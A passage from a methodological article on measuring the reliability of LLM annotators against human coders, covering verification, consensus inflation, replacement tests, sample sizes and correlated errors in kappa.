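| Cross-verification | 0.44 |
| All verified set-ups together | 0.51 |

The paper reports the rise from 0.32 to 0.51 as a 58% improvement. Self-verification helped most with labels that depend on the tutor's intention, such as probing the student's thinking. It helped little with praise, which the models already recognised from phrases like "Great job!".

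Cross-verification was less predictable. Gemini often improved Claude's labels, while GPT-5 often made Gemini's worse. The paper lists Claude checking GPT-5 among both the helpful and the harmful pairs, which is a reason for caution about its results for individual pairs.

The size of the overall gain is also uncertain, because Gemini helped produce the reference labels. One researcher and Gemini each labelled all the utterances, and they disagreed on 501. Another person chose between the two labels without knowing which was Gemini's, and chose Gemini's 53% of the time. Nobody reviewed the utterances on which the researcher and Gemini agreed, so any mistake they shared remained in the reference labels.

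By these counts, Gemini's labels matched about 88% of the final reference labels. But when Gemini labelled the same utterances without verification in the experiment, its agreement with the reference labels was low for most of the 11 labels. The paper doesn't explain the difference. If the prompt or the way the team split up the transcripts caused it, verification may partly have corrected an unusually poor first attempt. The experiment also has no condition in which a model labels each utterance a second time from scratch, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from checking rather than from a second try.

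There are still good reasons verification might work where discussion did not. A verifier examines every label, including those on which two raters would have agreed, whereas Borchers's agents discussed only their disagreements. It compares one label with the written definition and has no other agent to persuade or defer to. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash are also much stronger than the models Borchers used, and a model must interpret a definition correctly to detect a label that does not fit it.

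*From Argument Components to Graphs* notes that models often reinforce their initial errors when asked to check their own answers. Before relying on a verifier, a team should therefore test it on human-labelled items and check the results for each code separately.

### Reviewing codes from an assigned perspective

Human researchers sometimes ask an uninvolved colleague to challenge their analysis, a practice called peer debriefing. *Agent-as-Peer-Debriefer* (Lin, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) imitates this practice in a system that develops codes from interviews instead of applying a fixed codebook. One agent proposes codes, groups them into themes and explains its choices. A reviewer agent then checks the codes from an assigned perspective and can keep, rename, move, merge or split them.

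Lin and colleagues tried reviewers with three perspectives. In one example, an interviewee says that team members start blaming each other whenever a bug turns up. A theory-driven reviewer might label this "Absence of Psychological Safety". A data-driven reviewer, which stays close to the speaker's words, might label it "Finger-Pointing When Bugs Are Found". An applied reviewer, which looks for something a manager could act on, might choose "Need for Blame-Free Post-Mortem Process".

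For 39 interviews with software professionals, 23.6% of GPT-5's initial codes resembled a code in the human codebook. That share rose to 46.9% after review from the applied perspective, but only to 32.3% after review with no assigned perspective, so the larger gain did not come from review alone.

A program judged whether the model's codes resembled the human ones by their names, which doesn't show that the model and the humans would apply similarly named codes to the same passages. The theory-driven and applied reviewers tended to merge codes, and their final lists covered fewer of the human codes. The data-driven reviewer raised coverage from 70.6% to 88.2%, but only 28.2% of its codes resembled a human one. A team drafting a codebook could use several perspectives to collect possible codes and let people choose among them.

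When a codebook already exists, agents' reasons for their labels can show which codes need work. *Disagreement as Data* (Tajik, Simon and colleagues, 2026) compared the written reasoning of pairs of agents that used the same tutoring codebook as Borchers and colleagues. In 23% of 9,746 comparisons, the agents chose the same label but gave different reasoning, which the labels alone would not show. That share depends on the cutoff the researchers chose for counting reasoning as similar. But the reasoning varied more on codes that human raters had found harder, such as checking a student's understanding (human kappa 0.60), than on greetings (0.85).

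### Agreement after a discussion is not reliability

In *How AI Coders Discuss, Disagree, and Reach Consensus*, Kim and Mitchell (2026) had two GPT-4o-mini raters code texts from education, law, sociology and medicine, with five codes in each field. The raters marked each code as present, absent or undecidable. They discussed conflicting answers for up to three rounds and wrote a new rule whenever they agreed. Then both recoded all the texts, with the discussions and new rules in their prompts.

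Kappa between the two raters was above 0.85 for every code, which would meet even Krippendorff's threshold for firm conclusions. But F1 against the datasets' existing labels ranged from 0.31 to 0.89, averaging 0.68. Both raters were the same model, with the temperature at 0 for coding, so they would probably have agreed closely even without a discussion, and their kappa mainly measures how consistently the model repeats its own answers.

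Recoding was more accurate after longer discussions and after discussions that left more conflicts unresolved. Kim and Mitchell suggest that arguing over borderline cases brings out details that clarify a code, but they did not vary the amount of argument experimentally. Accuracy was also higher when fewer conflicts ended with the correct label, which is odd if the raters were learning from the arguments. Differences between the codes could explain both patterns.

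Discussion can lead LLM raters to agree even when the text is ambiguous. In *Emergent Convergence in Multi-Agent LLM Annotation*, Parfenova, Denzler and Pfeffer (2025) simulated 7,500 discussions in which groups of models proposed short codes for online comments that human annotators had strongly disagreed about. Over successive rounds, the models' codes became more alike and their language more confident, with more words like "clearly" relative to words like "might".

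Hayes and Krippendorff require reliability data to come from observers "working independently of each other", because raters who have seen each other's answers can use those answers as well as the codebook. Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, gives the same rule and warns that settling doubts by consensus yields "deceptively higher inter-coder agreements".

Suppose two raters label 100 incident reports and disagree on 30, with a kappa of 0.35. If the second rater then adopts the first rater's label in all 30 cases, kappa rises to 1, but the increase reflects only that deference. The final labels are the same ones the first rater would have produced alone.

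People have the same problem when they discuss labels in a coding meeting, where they may defer to a senior colleague, go along with the majority or trade concessions. Many researchers nonetheless assume that involving several coders improves validity by limiting subjectivity, as Halpin (2025) points out in *Navigating Consensus in Team-Based Qualitative Research*. An LLM verifier is no more independent than these coders, because it has read the first label and the reason for it before it answers.

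A team that wants to use discussion or cross-verification should therefore save every rater's labels before any rater sees another's, and calculate kappa or alpha only from those labels. The labels revised afterward can still serve as the final data if they match human labels better. The team can add rules that come out of a discussion to the codebook, which then needs a fresh test, as it would after any other revision.

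The saved labels show how reliable the individual raters are, but the labels they agree on together may be more or less reliable. To measure the reliability of the agreed labels, researchers can treat each discussion group as one rater, have two groups label the same items without contact, and compare their final labels. Similarly, two models can each check their own labels and still count as separate raters, as long as neither sees the other's output.

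## Measuring agreement between models and humans

Suppose a model and a human coder label the same texts separately and reach an alpha of 0.45. Whether that is good depends on how well people agree with one another on those texts. Nakamura and colleagues coded texts from 14 published political science studies, and the alpha among the three coders ranged from 0.87 for negative campaigning to −0.02 for emotive rhetoric in parliaments. A model that reached 0.45 with each coder would be a poor substitute for a person in coding negative campaigning. But the three coders reached only 0.36 when identifying advice on the art of rulership in medieval texts, so a model with the same score there would agree with each of them better than they agreed with one another.

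The agreement that people reach with one another is the human baseline. It has to come from the same items and the same codebook, because kappa and alpha both change with the difficulty of the texts and the frequency of the code. A figure from someone else's trained coders on other texts won't do. A full comparison has three parts:

- **Human with human**, for every pair of people. This measures how reproducible the coding is when people do it.
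- **Model with each human**, one person at a time. If the average is close to the human baseline, the model agrees with people about as well as another person would.
- **Model with model**, for every pair of models. This measures how much the labels depend on the choice of model, although models can also agree because they make the same mistakes.

Each agreement figure needs a confidence interval, usually computed with the bootstrap. From 100 coded items, a program draws 100 at random, returning each to the pool before the next draw, so some items appear more than once and others not at all. It recalculates the agreement and repeats the process a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval. The program should draw whole items with all their labels, because a hard text affects every rater.

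The same draws give an interval for the difference between model–human and human–human agreement, which matters most for the decision. Checking whether the two separate intervals overlap is cruder, because a difficult set of texts lowers both agreement figures together, so the difference can be clear even when the intervals overlap.

### Fourteen studies coded again

Nakamura and colleagues took one yes-or-no concept from each of the 14 studies and drew 100 texts at random from each study's collection. Thirteen studies came from leading general journals. The team included the fourteenth, on speeches that present climate change as a security threat, as a hard case. The three authors, all doctoral students, coded every text without discussing it. Thirteen models, from the small Mistral-7B to GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, used the same codebooks.

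The table splits the studies in half by how well the three people agreed. The ranges in the second row exclude Mistral-7B, which did worse than the others.

| | Higher human agreement (7 studies) | Lower human agreement (7 studies) |
|---|---|---|
| Human with human, alpha | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Model with human, alpha | 0.47–0.64 | 0.29–0.44 |
| Model matches a third person when the other two agree | 89% | 81% |
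| Model matches a third person when the other two disagree | 66% | 65% |
| Disagreement among models when humans are unanimous | 0.075 | 0.085 |
| Disagreement among models when humans are split | 0.250 | 0.239 |

Twelve of the 13 models therefore agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another, and in the harder half they did slightly better than that. This could happen if the models were more accurate than individual people. If raters' errors are unrelated, the correlation between two raters is the product of their correlations with the right answer. Two people who each correlate 0.53 with the right answer would then correlate 0.28 with each other, while a model that correlates 0.75 with the right answer would correlate 0.40 with each person. Shared mistakes between models and people could also produce this pattern.

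The lower rows show where the disagreement is. When two of the three people disagree on a yes-or-no code, the third must agree with one of them, so the 65–66% is also how often the models sided with the majority. The last two rows measure disagreement among the models as 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that answered yes. This is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they are evenly divided. With 13 models, one dissenter gives 0.14 and two give 0.26, so on texts that split the humans, the models typically disagreed about as much as they would with two dissenters.

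People also disagreed more on the texts that the models coded inconsistently. The team gave each of its 165 American crowd workers 20 texts, the ten on which the models had agreed most and the ten on which they had agreed least. The workers disagreed more on the second ten, and they consistently agreed with the authors less than the models did. For two of the studies, five specialists with doctorates coded texts selected in the same way. They agreed with one another 93% of the time on the texts with high model agreement and 60% on those with low model agreement.

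Nakamura and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguous texts and rules, and that a mismatch with a human label is not automatically the model's error. There is strong evidence that models and people find the same texts hard, but these figures don't show whether a hard text is ambiguous or has a single right answer that most raters miss.

The main limitation is the human coders, who were the authors themselves. They knew what the study was meant to test and had no training, pilot round or discussion. They acknowledge that a trained team would probably have agreed better, as the trained coders of European summit statements did. GPT-5.5, one of the 13 models tested, also helped draft the codebooks from the published articles.

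In three studies, the authors disagreed with the original annotators no more than they disagreed with one another. The main results also held for three more papers that had their own detailed codebooks. The comparison is therefore good evidence that recent models can match attentive people who have only the written rules, but it doesn't show that they match a trained team.

### Comparing a model with a consensus

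Many studies compare the model with a consensus of several people but compare the people only with one another. This favours the model. Suppose three people each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, with unrelated errors. Two of them agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of items. The majority of the three is right more often than any one of them, on 89.6% of items. A model that is also right 80% of the time agrees with this majority on

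0.8 × 0.896 + 0.2 × 0.104 ≈ 74%

of items. The model is exactly as good as each person, but it appears to be six points better.

Comparing each person with the same majority creates the opposite problem, because that person's vote helped decide the majority. In this example, a person would match the majority 84% of the time, and the equally good model would seem ten points worse.

In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) studied how chatbots respond to people in distress. Two clinically trained raters and two models scored the responses on three behaviours: soothing the user, reframing the situation, and endorsing the user's view of it. Agreement is measured by weighted kappa.

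| | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert with expert | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Qwen with the experts' average | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Claude with the experts' average | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Qwen with Claude | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

On endorsement, the models reach kappas of 0.63–0.65 with the average of two experts' ratings, while the experts reach 0.40 with each other. Chi and colleagues rightly warn against concluding that the models agree with the experts far better than the experts agree with each other, because averaging two ratings removes some of each expert's individual variation. If the kappas behave roughly like correlations, a third expert as good as the first two would be expected to reach about 0.48 with their average (0.40 / √((1 + 0.40) / 2)). Averaging therefore explains about a third of the gap. Chance could explain much of the rest, since the experts'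 0.40 comes from 60 responses and has a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.64.

A comparison between a person and a model is fair when both are scored against the same labels and neither helped to produce them. Hudde and Taflinger (2026), in *A Golden Era for Open-Ended Questions?*, made such a comparison using 1,419 survey answers about dating supporters of the other political party. The two researchers agreed on labels from a scheme of 15 codes. Two student assistants and several models then applied the written scheme, and the most advanced models matched the researchers' labels more often than the students did. This shows only that those models were better than two students at reproducing the judgement of two researchers. When there is no separate benchmark, a team can leave out one human rater at a time and score both that rater and the model against the remaining raters.

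### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this idea into a statistical test of whether a model can replace a human rater. It needs at least three people and usually 50 to 100 items. For categories, it works as follows:

1. Leave out one person. For each item, find the share of the remaining people who chose the same label as the model, and the share who chose the same label as the person left out.
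2. Give the model a point if its share is at least as high as the person's, and give the person a point if the reverse is true. A tie gives both a point. Dividing the points by the number of items gives two rates, ρ(model) and ρ(human).
3. Subtract an allowance, ε, from the human rate, because a model costs less than a person. Calderon and colleagues use 0.2 when the people are experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowd workers.
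4. Use a paired t-test to check whether ρ(model) is significantly higher than ρ(human) − ε. If it is, the model beats that person.
5. Repeat this for each person, with a correction for running several tests. The winning rate is the share of people the model beats, and a rate of at least 0.5 is a pass.

Suppose three skilled raters, A, B and C, and a model each decide whether 100 incident reports describe psychological harm. The three people agree on 71 reports, and the model disagrees with them on 12 of those. On the other 29, one person disagrees with the other two. The model agrees with the majority on 3 of the 4 reports where A is the one who differs, 8 of the 10 where B is, and 12 of the 15 where C is.

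When C is left out, the model does better than C on the 12 reports where the model matches A and B but C matches neither. C does better on the 12 where the model contradicts all three raters. The other 76 are ties, including those where A and B disagree, since any answer then matches exactly one of them.

| Left out | Model ahead | Person ahead | Ties | ρ(model) | ρ(human) | p-value with ε = 0.15 |
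|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 12 | 85 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.06 |
| B | 8 | 12 | 80 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.008 |
| C | 12 | 12 | 76 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.001 |

After the correction, the model still beats B and C but not A, so its winning rate is 0.67 and it passes. However, it agrees with the average person on only 76% of reports, while two people agree on 81%. It passes because of the allowance, and with ε at 0.10 it would beat nobody. A team should therefore choose ε before seeing the results and explain the choice.

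The 12 reports on which the model contradicts every human rater are worth checking for a pattern. They might be scattered at random, or they might all be reports in which a child describes distress indirectly. The winning rate would be the same in both cases, but in the second the model's codes would distort any finding about such children.

Calderon and colleagues tried the test on ten datasets with six models from 2024. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. But the results depended on what the raters had to judge, so a single pass for a whole dataset can hide weaknesses. On images of skin lesions, every model tested passed on colour features, but the models struggled with shape, such as whether a lesion was asymmetrical.

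The test depends on each person's labels, so it suits a small, stable team better than a crowd in which each person labels a few items. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), including all three creators of the original test, present a version for crowds in *AltRA-Test*. It calculates alpha for three human labels per item, then recalculates it with the model's label in place of one of the three. By default, disagreement (one minus alpha) may rise by no more than 10%, so if the human labels have an alpha of 0.60, the mixed group's alpha must stay above 0.56. The program uses a bootstrap to check that it does so reliably.

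With one standard prompt, 18 models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 35%. The share rises to 47% if each model uses the best of up to five prompting methods, but trying several methods also gives it more chances to pass by luck. Results varied greatly by dataset. Every model, including the small ones, passed on the sentiment of restaurant reviews, but none passed on a dataset about loneliness, where human raters had an alpha of 0.90 and replacing one of them with even the best model lowered it to 0.61.

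### What a pass leaves open

Both tests compare the model with a particular group of people, so passing means less when those people are poor raters. Calderon and colleagues warn that researchers could misuse their test by deliberately choosing poor raters. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a model that answered at random began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1, and they recommend their test only when human alpha is at least 0.2. The choice of raters can make a large difference. Chi and colleagues also asked members of the public to rate the chatbot responses, and a single lay rater's reliability on endorsement was only 0.08, where 1 is perfect.

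A model can also pass against all raters combined and still fail against some groups of them. Omar and colleagues studied safety ratings of chatbot conversations from people in 13 overlapping groups defined by age, education, gender and race. Four models passed against everyone together, but only one of them passed against each group separately. The other three failed with Latinx raters. For a project on harms to a particular community, the result for that community is the relevant one.

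Neither test can detect a mistake that the model shares with the people, because both treat human agreement as the standard.

### Which items to check

Checking only the items that a model labelled as harmful shows how many of those labels are right, but not how many harmful items the model missed. Teams may do this because random samples contain few harmful items. Adding some items that the model labelled as not harmful helps, but only if the team corrects for the unequal sampling.

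Suppose 50 of 1,000 reports describe a certain harm. The model flags 60 reports, 40 of them correctly, so it finds 80% of the cases and misses 10. The team then checks 50 flagged and 50 unflagged reports. On average, the flagged sample contains about 33 real cases and the unflagged sample about 0.5. If the team calculates the share of cases found directly from these counts, it gets about 98% instead of 80%.

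Weighting each checked report by the number of reports it represents brings the estimate back to 80% on average. Each flagged report in the sample represents 1.2 reports, and each unflagged one represents 18.8. But any one sample may be far off. There is a 58% chance that the 50 unflagged reports include none of the 10 missed cases, and then even the weighted estimate is 100%. To measure missed cases well, a team has to read many more of the items the model rejected.

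Chi and colleagues chose their 60 responses to cover the whole range of Qwen's endorsement scores, so that the experts would see enough examples of an uncommon behaviour. They say the sample can't show how common endorsement is. The kappas from this sample may not apply to ordinary responses either, because those have a different mix of clear and borderline cases. A simple random sample avoids these problems, and a team can add a second sample for rare codes and report it separately.

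### Averages that hide rare codes

A single kappa for a whole codebook depends mostly on the common codes. In *When LLMs Fall Short in Deductive Coding*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) coded medical students' questions to a simulated patient. More than half were routine background questions. A small language model they had trained for the task reached an overall kappa of 0.62 on 500 turns of dialogue. Kappa was 0.80 for questions in a logical diagnostic order but about zero for four rarer codes, including off-topic remarks and repeated questions.

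In another part of the study, GPT-4o, an older model, worked from the codebook without training on examples. Its kappa ranged from 0.75 for routine questions to 0.11 for vague ones. Li and colleagues point out that the rare codes were often the important ones, because they captured the students' reasoning.

Results for each code are informative only if the code has enough true cases. In the sample of 500 turns, the four codes with a kappa of zero had ten, four, one and one true cases. Whether a model finds a single case is almost no evidence of how it will do on the next. If a code applies to 2% of items, a random sample needs about 1,500 items to contain 30 cases. The number of true cases should therefore appear next to each coefficient.

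### How many items are enough

For an observed agreement rate p on n items, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The table applies this to 80% agreement. The last column gives the result as kappa, assuming both raters apply the code to half the items. Chance agreement is then 50%, and kappa is 0.60.

| Items | Agreement of 80% | Kappa of 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 69–91% | 0.38–0.82 |
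| 100 | 72–88% | 0.44–0.76 |
| 400 | 76–84% | 0.52–0.68 |

Halving the width of kappa's confidence interval takes four times as many items. With 50 items, the interval includes both values too low for Krippendorff's standard and values high enough for firm conclusions. Even 400 items leave some doubt about whether kappa reaches his 0.67 threshold for tentative conclusions. The intervals are wider for rare codes. If two raters each apply a code to 10 of 100 items and agree on 92 of the 100, kappa is about 0.56, with a margin of error of roughly 0.30.

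The formula is also unreliable when agreement is near 100%. If two raters agree on all 50 items, it gives a zero-width interval, even though the result is consistent with a true disagreement rate of up to about 6%.

The advice that 50 to 100 items are enough for a replacement test is consistent with these intervals, because the test produces only one yes-or-no verdict for all the codes together and includes an allowance in the model's favour. Calderon and colleagues found that models usually needed 100 to 150 items when the allowance was only 0.1. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a model that was truly better than the people passed 88% of the time with 100 items and 98% with 200. A researcher who wants to know how well a model recognises each of ten codes needs many more items.

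The number of people per item also matters. A budget of 300 human labels could cover 300 items once or 100 items three times. The first option gives a more precise comparison with one person but no human baseline. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary* (2024) tested this trade-off on seven datasets used to evaluate models and found that using fewer items with more ratings each could make results more reproducible with fewer ratings in total. For a replacement test, three people per item is the practical minimum. Beyond that, adding items usually helps more than adding a fourth person. Omar and colleagues found only modest gains from comparing larger groups.

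### What to report

A reader should be able to judge the comparison without trusting a single coefficient. The report should contain:

- **All three kinds of agreement** on the same items, with confidence intervals and the number of items. If the model is also compared with a consensus, the report should explain who formed it and give a human score against a consensus that excludes that person.
- **Results for each code**, with the number of true cases and the counts of matches, missed cases and false alarms. For a replacement test, the report should also state the allowance and the reason for it.
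- **Who the people were**, what training they had, and whether they labelled blind. The experts in the study by Chi and colleagues did not see the models' labels, so they could not defer to them.
- **How the team chose the items**, including any use of a model's labels in the selection, and whether it held them out while revising the codebook and prompt.
- **The exact model version**, the date, the full prompt and the settings. The result applies to that combination, so a team that switches to a newer model halfway through a project should run the comparison again on the same human-labelled items.

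Where privacy allows, the team should also publish every rater's label for every item, so that others can calculate a different coefficient or find items where the model's label differed from every other rater's.

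## How shared mistakes raise measured agreement

When two raters give an item the same wrong label, kappa and alpha count it as agreement. Raters who often make the same mistakes therefore look more reliable than they are. Medical statisticians faced this problem long before language models existed, because doctors often have several imperfect tests for a disease and no perfect one to check them against. Their results apply to LLM raters too, and the basic effect can be derived with a little algebra.

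### Kappa when errors are correlated

Suppose two raters decide whether incident reports describe psychological harm, and half of the reports do. Each rater is right with probability a, and is as likely to miss a real case as to raise a false alarm. The error correlation, r, is 0 if their mistakes fall on the same reports only as often as chance predicts, and 1 if they always do.

With independent errors, both raters are right on a² of the reports and both are wrong on (1 − a)². Correlation raises each share by r × a(1 − a), the covariance of the errors:

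both right = a² + r × a(1 − a)

both wrong = (1 − a)² + r × a(1 − a)

Together these give an observed agreement of 1 − 2a(1 − a)(1 − r). Both raters answer yes half the time, so chance agreement is 0.5, and kappa is

κ = 1 − 4a(1 − a)(1 − r)

The medical literature uses the same covariance term. *Conditional Dependence Between Tests Affects the Diagnosis and Surveillance of Animal Diseases* (Stryhn, Lind and colleagues, 2000) relates it to kappa for pairs of blood tests on pigs and cattle.

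The table applies the formula to three pairs of raters.

| Per 100 reports | 80% accurate, r = 0 | 80% accurate, r = 0.5 | 91.2% accurate, r = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 72 | 83.2 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 12 | 0.8 |
| Disagree | 32 | 16 | 16 |
| Kappa | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Share of agreed labels that are wrong | 6% | 14% | 1% |

Kappa rises from 0.36 in the first column to 0.68 in the second, just above Krippendorff's threshold for tentative conclusions (alpha is almost the same as kappa here). But neither rater has improved, and 14% of the labels they agree on are now wrong, up from 6%.

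The second and third pairs produce the same two-by-two table. In each pair, both raters say yes to 42 reports and no to 42, and they disagree on the other 16, with each rater saying yes to 8 of them. Kappa, alpha, AC1 and any other coefficient that uses only these four counts are therefore the same for both pairs. Agreement alone cannot show whether raters are accurate or make the same mistakes, and coding more reports would not help because it would only estimate the same four proportions more precisely.

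### The same inflation in a comparison with people

Suppose a person who is right 90% of the time labels the same reports as a model that is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, they agree on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of reports, and kappa is 0.48. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they agree on 86% and kappa is 0.72. Per 100 reports, the model repeats 2 of the person's 10 mistakes when errors are independent and 8 when they are correlated.

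Two people who are each right 90% of the time and err independently have a kappa of 0.64. The model with correlated errors would therefore appear to agree with the person more than a second person does, although it makes twice as many mistakes. If the two people also shared mistakes, their kappa would rise too, to 0.82 at r = 0.5. A comparison with the human baseline thus depends partly on which raters share more mistakes.

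*A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a medical example with hypothetical numbers. Out of 100 patients who have the disease, the reference test finds 50 and a new test finds 80. A researcher who trusts the reference test counts the 50 patients it missed as healthy, and so calculates the new test's sensitivity (the share of real cases that it finds) from the other 50 alone. If the two tests miss patients independently, the new test finds 40 of the 50 patients that the reference test found, which gives the correct sensitivity of 80%. If the tests' results have a correlation of 0.4 among patients with the disease, the new test finds 48 of those 50 and only 32 of the 50 that the reference test missed, so its sensitivity appears to be 96%.

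Statisticians have methods to correct for an imperfect reference test, but *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* found that all the methods it compared did poorly when the new test and the reference were correlated. The methods assume independence, so this result is expected. Models that grade other models cause a similar distortion. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that these graders overrate weaker models because they mark a wrong answer as correct when they would have given the same answer.

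### More unknowns than the labels can settle

Outside this symmetrical example, a yes-or-no code requires estimating the share of items that are real cases, along with each rater's sensitivity (the share of real cases the rater identifies) and specificity (the share of non-cases the rater correctly leaves out). Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, count five unknowns for two raters. The two-by-two table supplies only three independent numbers, because its four counts must add up to the total. Allowing for correlated errors adds two more unknowns, one for the real cases and one for the non-cases.

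*Bayesian Approaches to Modeling the Conditional Dependence Between Multiple Diagnostic Tests* (Dendukuri and Joseph, 2001) shows how wide the range of answers can be. Doctors had tested 162 Cambodian refugees in Canada for a parasitic worm, using a stool examination and a blood test. Both tests were positive for 38 people and negative for 35. Only the blood test was positive for 87, and only the stool examination was positive for 2.

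If the stool examination is perfect, 25% of the refugees had the worm and the blood test gave 87 false positives. If the blood test is perfect, 77% had the worm and the stool examination missed more than two thirds of them. Infinitely many other combinations of infection rate and test accuracy fit the table equally well. Dendukuri and Joseph use expert knowledge about the two tests to decide which combinations are plausible, so the result depends on that knowledge no matter how many people are tested.

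With three raters, each rater's accuracy can be estimated from the pattern of agreement, as the Dawid-Skene method does, but only if the raters err independently. Three raters can answer a yes-or-no item in eight ways, and the frequencies of those eight patterns give seven independent numbers for seven unknowns.

The earlier example shows what can go wrong. With half the items positive and symmetric, independent errors, the kappa between raters of accuracy a and b is (2a − 1)(2b − 1). Three kappas are then enough to work out three accuracies. For a person, H, and two models, M₁ and M₂, the person's accuracy h follows from

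(2h − 1)² = κ(H, M₁) × κ(H, M₂) / κ(M₁, M₂)

Suppose the person is right 90% of the time, each model is right 80% of the time, and the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5 with each other and none with the person's. Kappa is then 0.48 between the person and each model, and 0.68 between the models. The formula gives (2h − 1)² = 0.34, so the person's estimated accuracy, h, is 79%. The same calculation gives 91% for each model. The most accurate rater is therefore ranked last, and the error can't be detected from the labels because the estimates reproduce every observed count.

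Walter and Irwig warn that doctors with similar training may misclassify the same patients and make an independent colleague look less skilled. In a real case they give, three readers examined chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills, looking for thickening of the lining around the lungs. Assuming the readers' errors were independent, the second reader missed an estimated 36% of cases and the other two missed 24% and 25%. The second reader may have been less accurate, or the other two may have made the same mistakes.

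Torrance (1994), in *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests*, concludes that tests with correlated errors can "appear deceptively accurate". In one calculated scenario, 40% of patients had the disease and three observers each missed 25% of the cases. When two observers' errors were correlated at half the maximum level possible in that scenario, the standard method estimated that those two missed 15% of the cases and the independent observer missed 32%. At the maximum level, the estimates were 6% and 36%.

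Adding a fourth rater provides enough information to estimate some correlations, but someone still has to choose which ones the model includes. Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, found that with few tests, different choices can fit the data about equally well but imply different accuracies. Information from outside the panel is more useful. A US National Institutes of Health summary of their later work reports that the choice matters little once even a small percentage of patients have had a definitive test.

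### Difficult items and shared biases

Errors can correlate simply because some items are harder than others. Suppose two raters are right on 95% of the easy half of the items and 65% of the hard half, and err independently within each half. Each is 80% accurate overall. Both are wrong on 0.5 × 0.05² + 0.5 × 0.35² = 6.25% of items, compared with 4% if their errors were unrelated. The difference, divided by a(1 − a), is the correlation:

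r = (0.0625 − 0.04) / 0.16 ≈ 0.14

This raises kappa from 0.36 to 0.45. The covariance depends on the product of the two raters' changes in accuracy between easy and hard items. *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2017) derives this relationship for diagnostic tests. If one rater is equally accurate on easy and hard items, the product is zero and item difficulty creates no correlation between the raters' errors. In the paper's simulations, moderate effects of this kind caused little bias in the estimated accuracies.

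A shared bias can have a larger effect. Suppose both raters misread a rule in the codebook and always get the same 10 items in 100 wrong, with five missed cases and five false alarms. On the other 90, their mistakes are independent, and each rater's overall accuracy is still 80%. The error correlation is then 0.44 and kappa is 0.64.

*Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* (Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways that medical tests can make the same mistakes. Severe infections are easier for every test to detect, so two tests tend to miss the same mild ones. Other parasites in a patient's body can also cause false positives on several tests.

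Difficulty alone can raise r only up to a limit. On a yes-or-no code, a rater who cannot tell which answer is right can guess and be right half the time. For raters who are 80% accurate, difficulty alone produces the highest r when they are always right on 60% of items and guess on the other 40%, which gives r = 0.375. A higher r means that on some items the raters are more likely to choose the wrong answer than the right one.

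Suppose two raters independently label a yes-or-no item, each with probability q of being correct. They agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is never more than q when q is at least one half. So if two models agree with each other more often than they match the correct labels, by more than chance would explain, item difficulty alone cannot explain their agreement. This check requires correct labels, because two models that are both right will also agree with each other more often than with a mistaken reference.

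*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found this kind of excess when models graded material against written criteria. It lists possible causes including conventions that the human raters never wrote down, overly literal reading by all the models, similar training and a reluctance to give top marks. Its data could not separate them. The cause matters because a team can fix an unwritten convention by revising the codebook but cannot change how a company trained its model.

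### The effective number of raters

Correlated errors also reduce the benefit of a larger panel. Score each rater's answer on an item as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, and call the variance of this score v. If k raters are equally accurate and every pair has the same error correlation, the variance of their average error is

(v / k) × (1 + (k − 1)r)

The first factor is the variance for independent raters. The second arises because each rater's error also varies together with those of the k − 1 others. A panel of m independent raters would have a variance of v / m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of raters:

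m = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

| Error correlation | 3 raters | 5 raters | 9 raters | Unlimited raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 9 | Unlimited |
| 0.10 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 4 |
| 0.50 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2 |

A panel of any size is worth at most 1/r independent raters, so at a correlation of 0.25 the limit is four. When correlations differ between pairs, researchers usually put the average into the formula. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models, for which the formula gives 2.2 independent raters. The formula comes from survey research, where Leslie Kish used it in 1965 for samples of people in clusters, such as neighbours, whose answers tend to be alike.

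The formula is most directly useful for judging how precise an average is. Ten LLM raters that label 100 items produce 1,000 labels, but the sample size is still 100, so a significance test that treats the labels as independent observations will underestimate the uncertainty. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, created ten raters by giving each of five models two different prompts, and had them choose the better of two chatbot answers. The raters' average correlation was 0.21, so such a test understates the variance by a factor of 2.85. On one type of task, the difference was significant in 79% of samples of 100 items when every label was treated as independent, and in 52% when each item was counted once.

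### Majority votes and the Condorcet jury theorem

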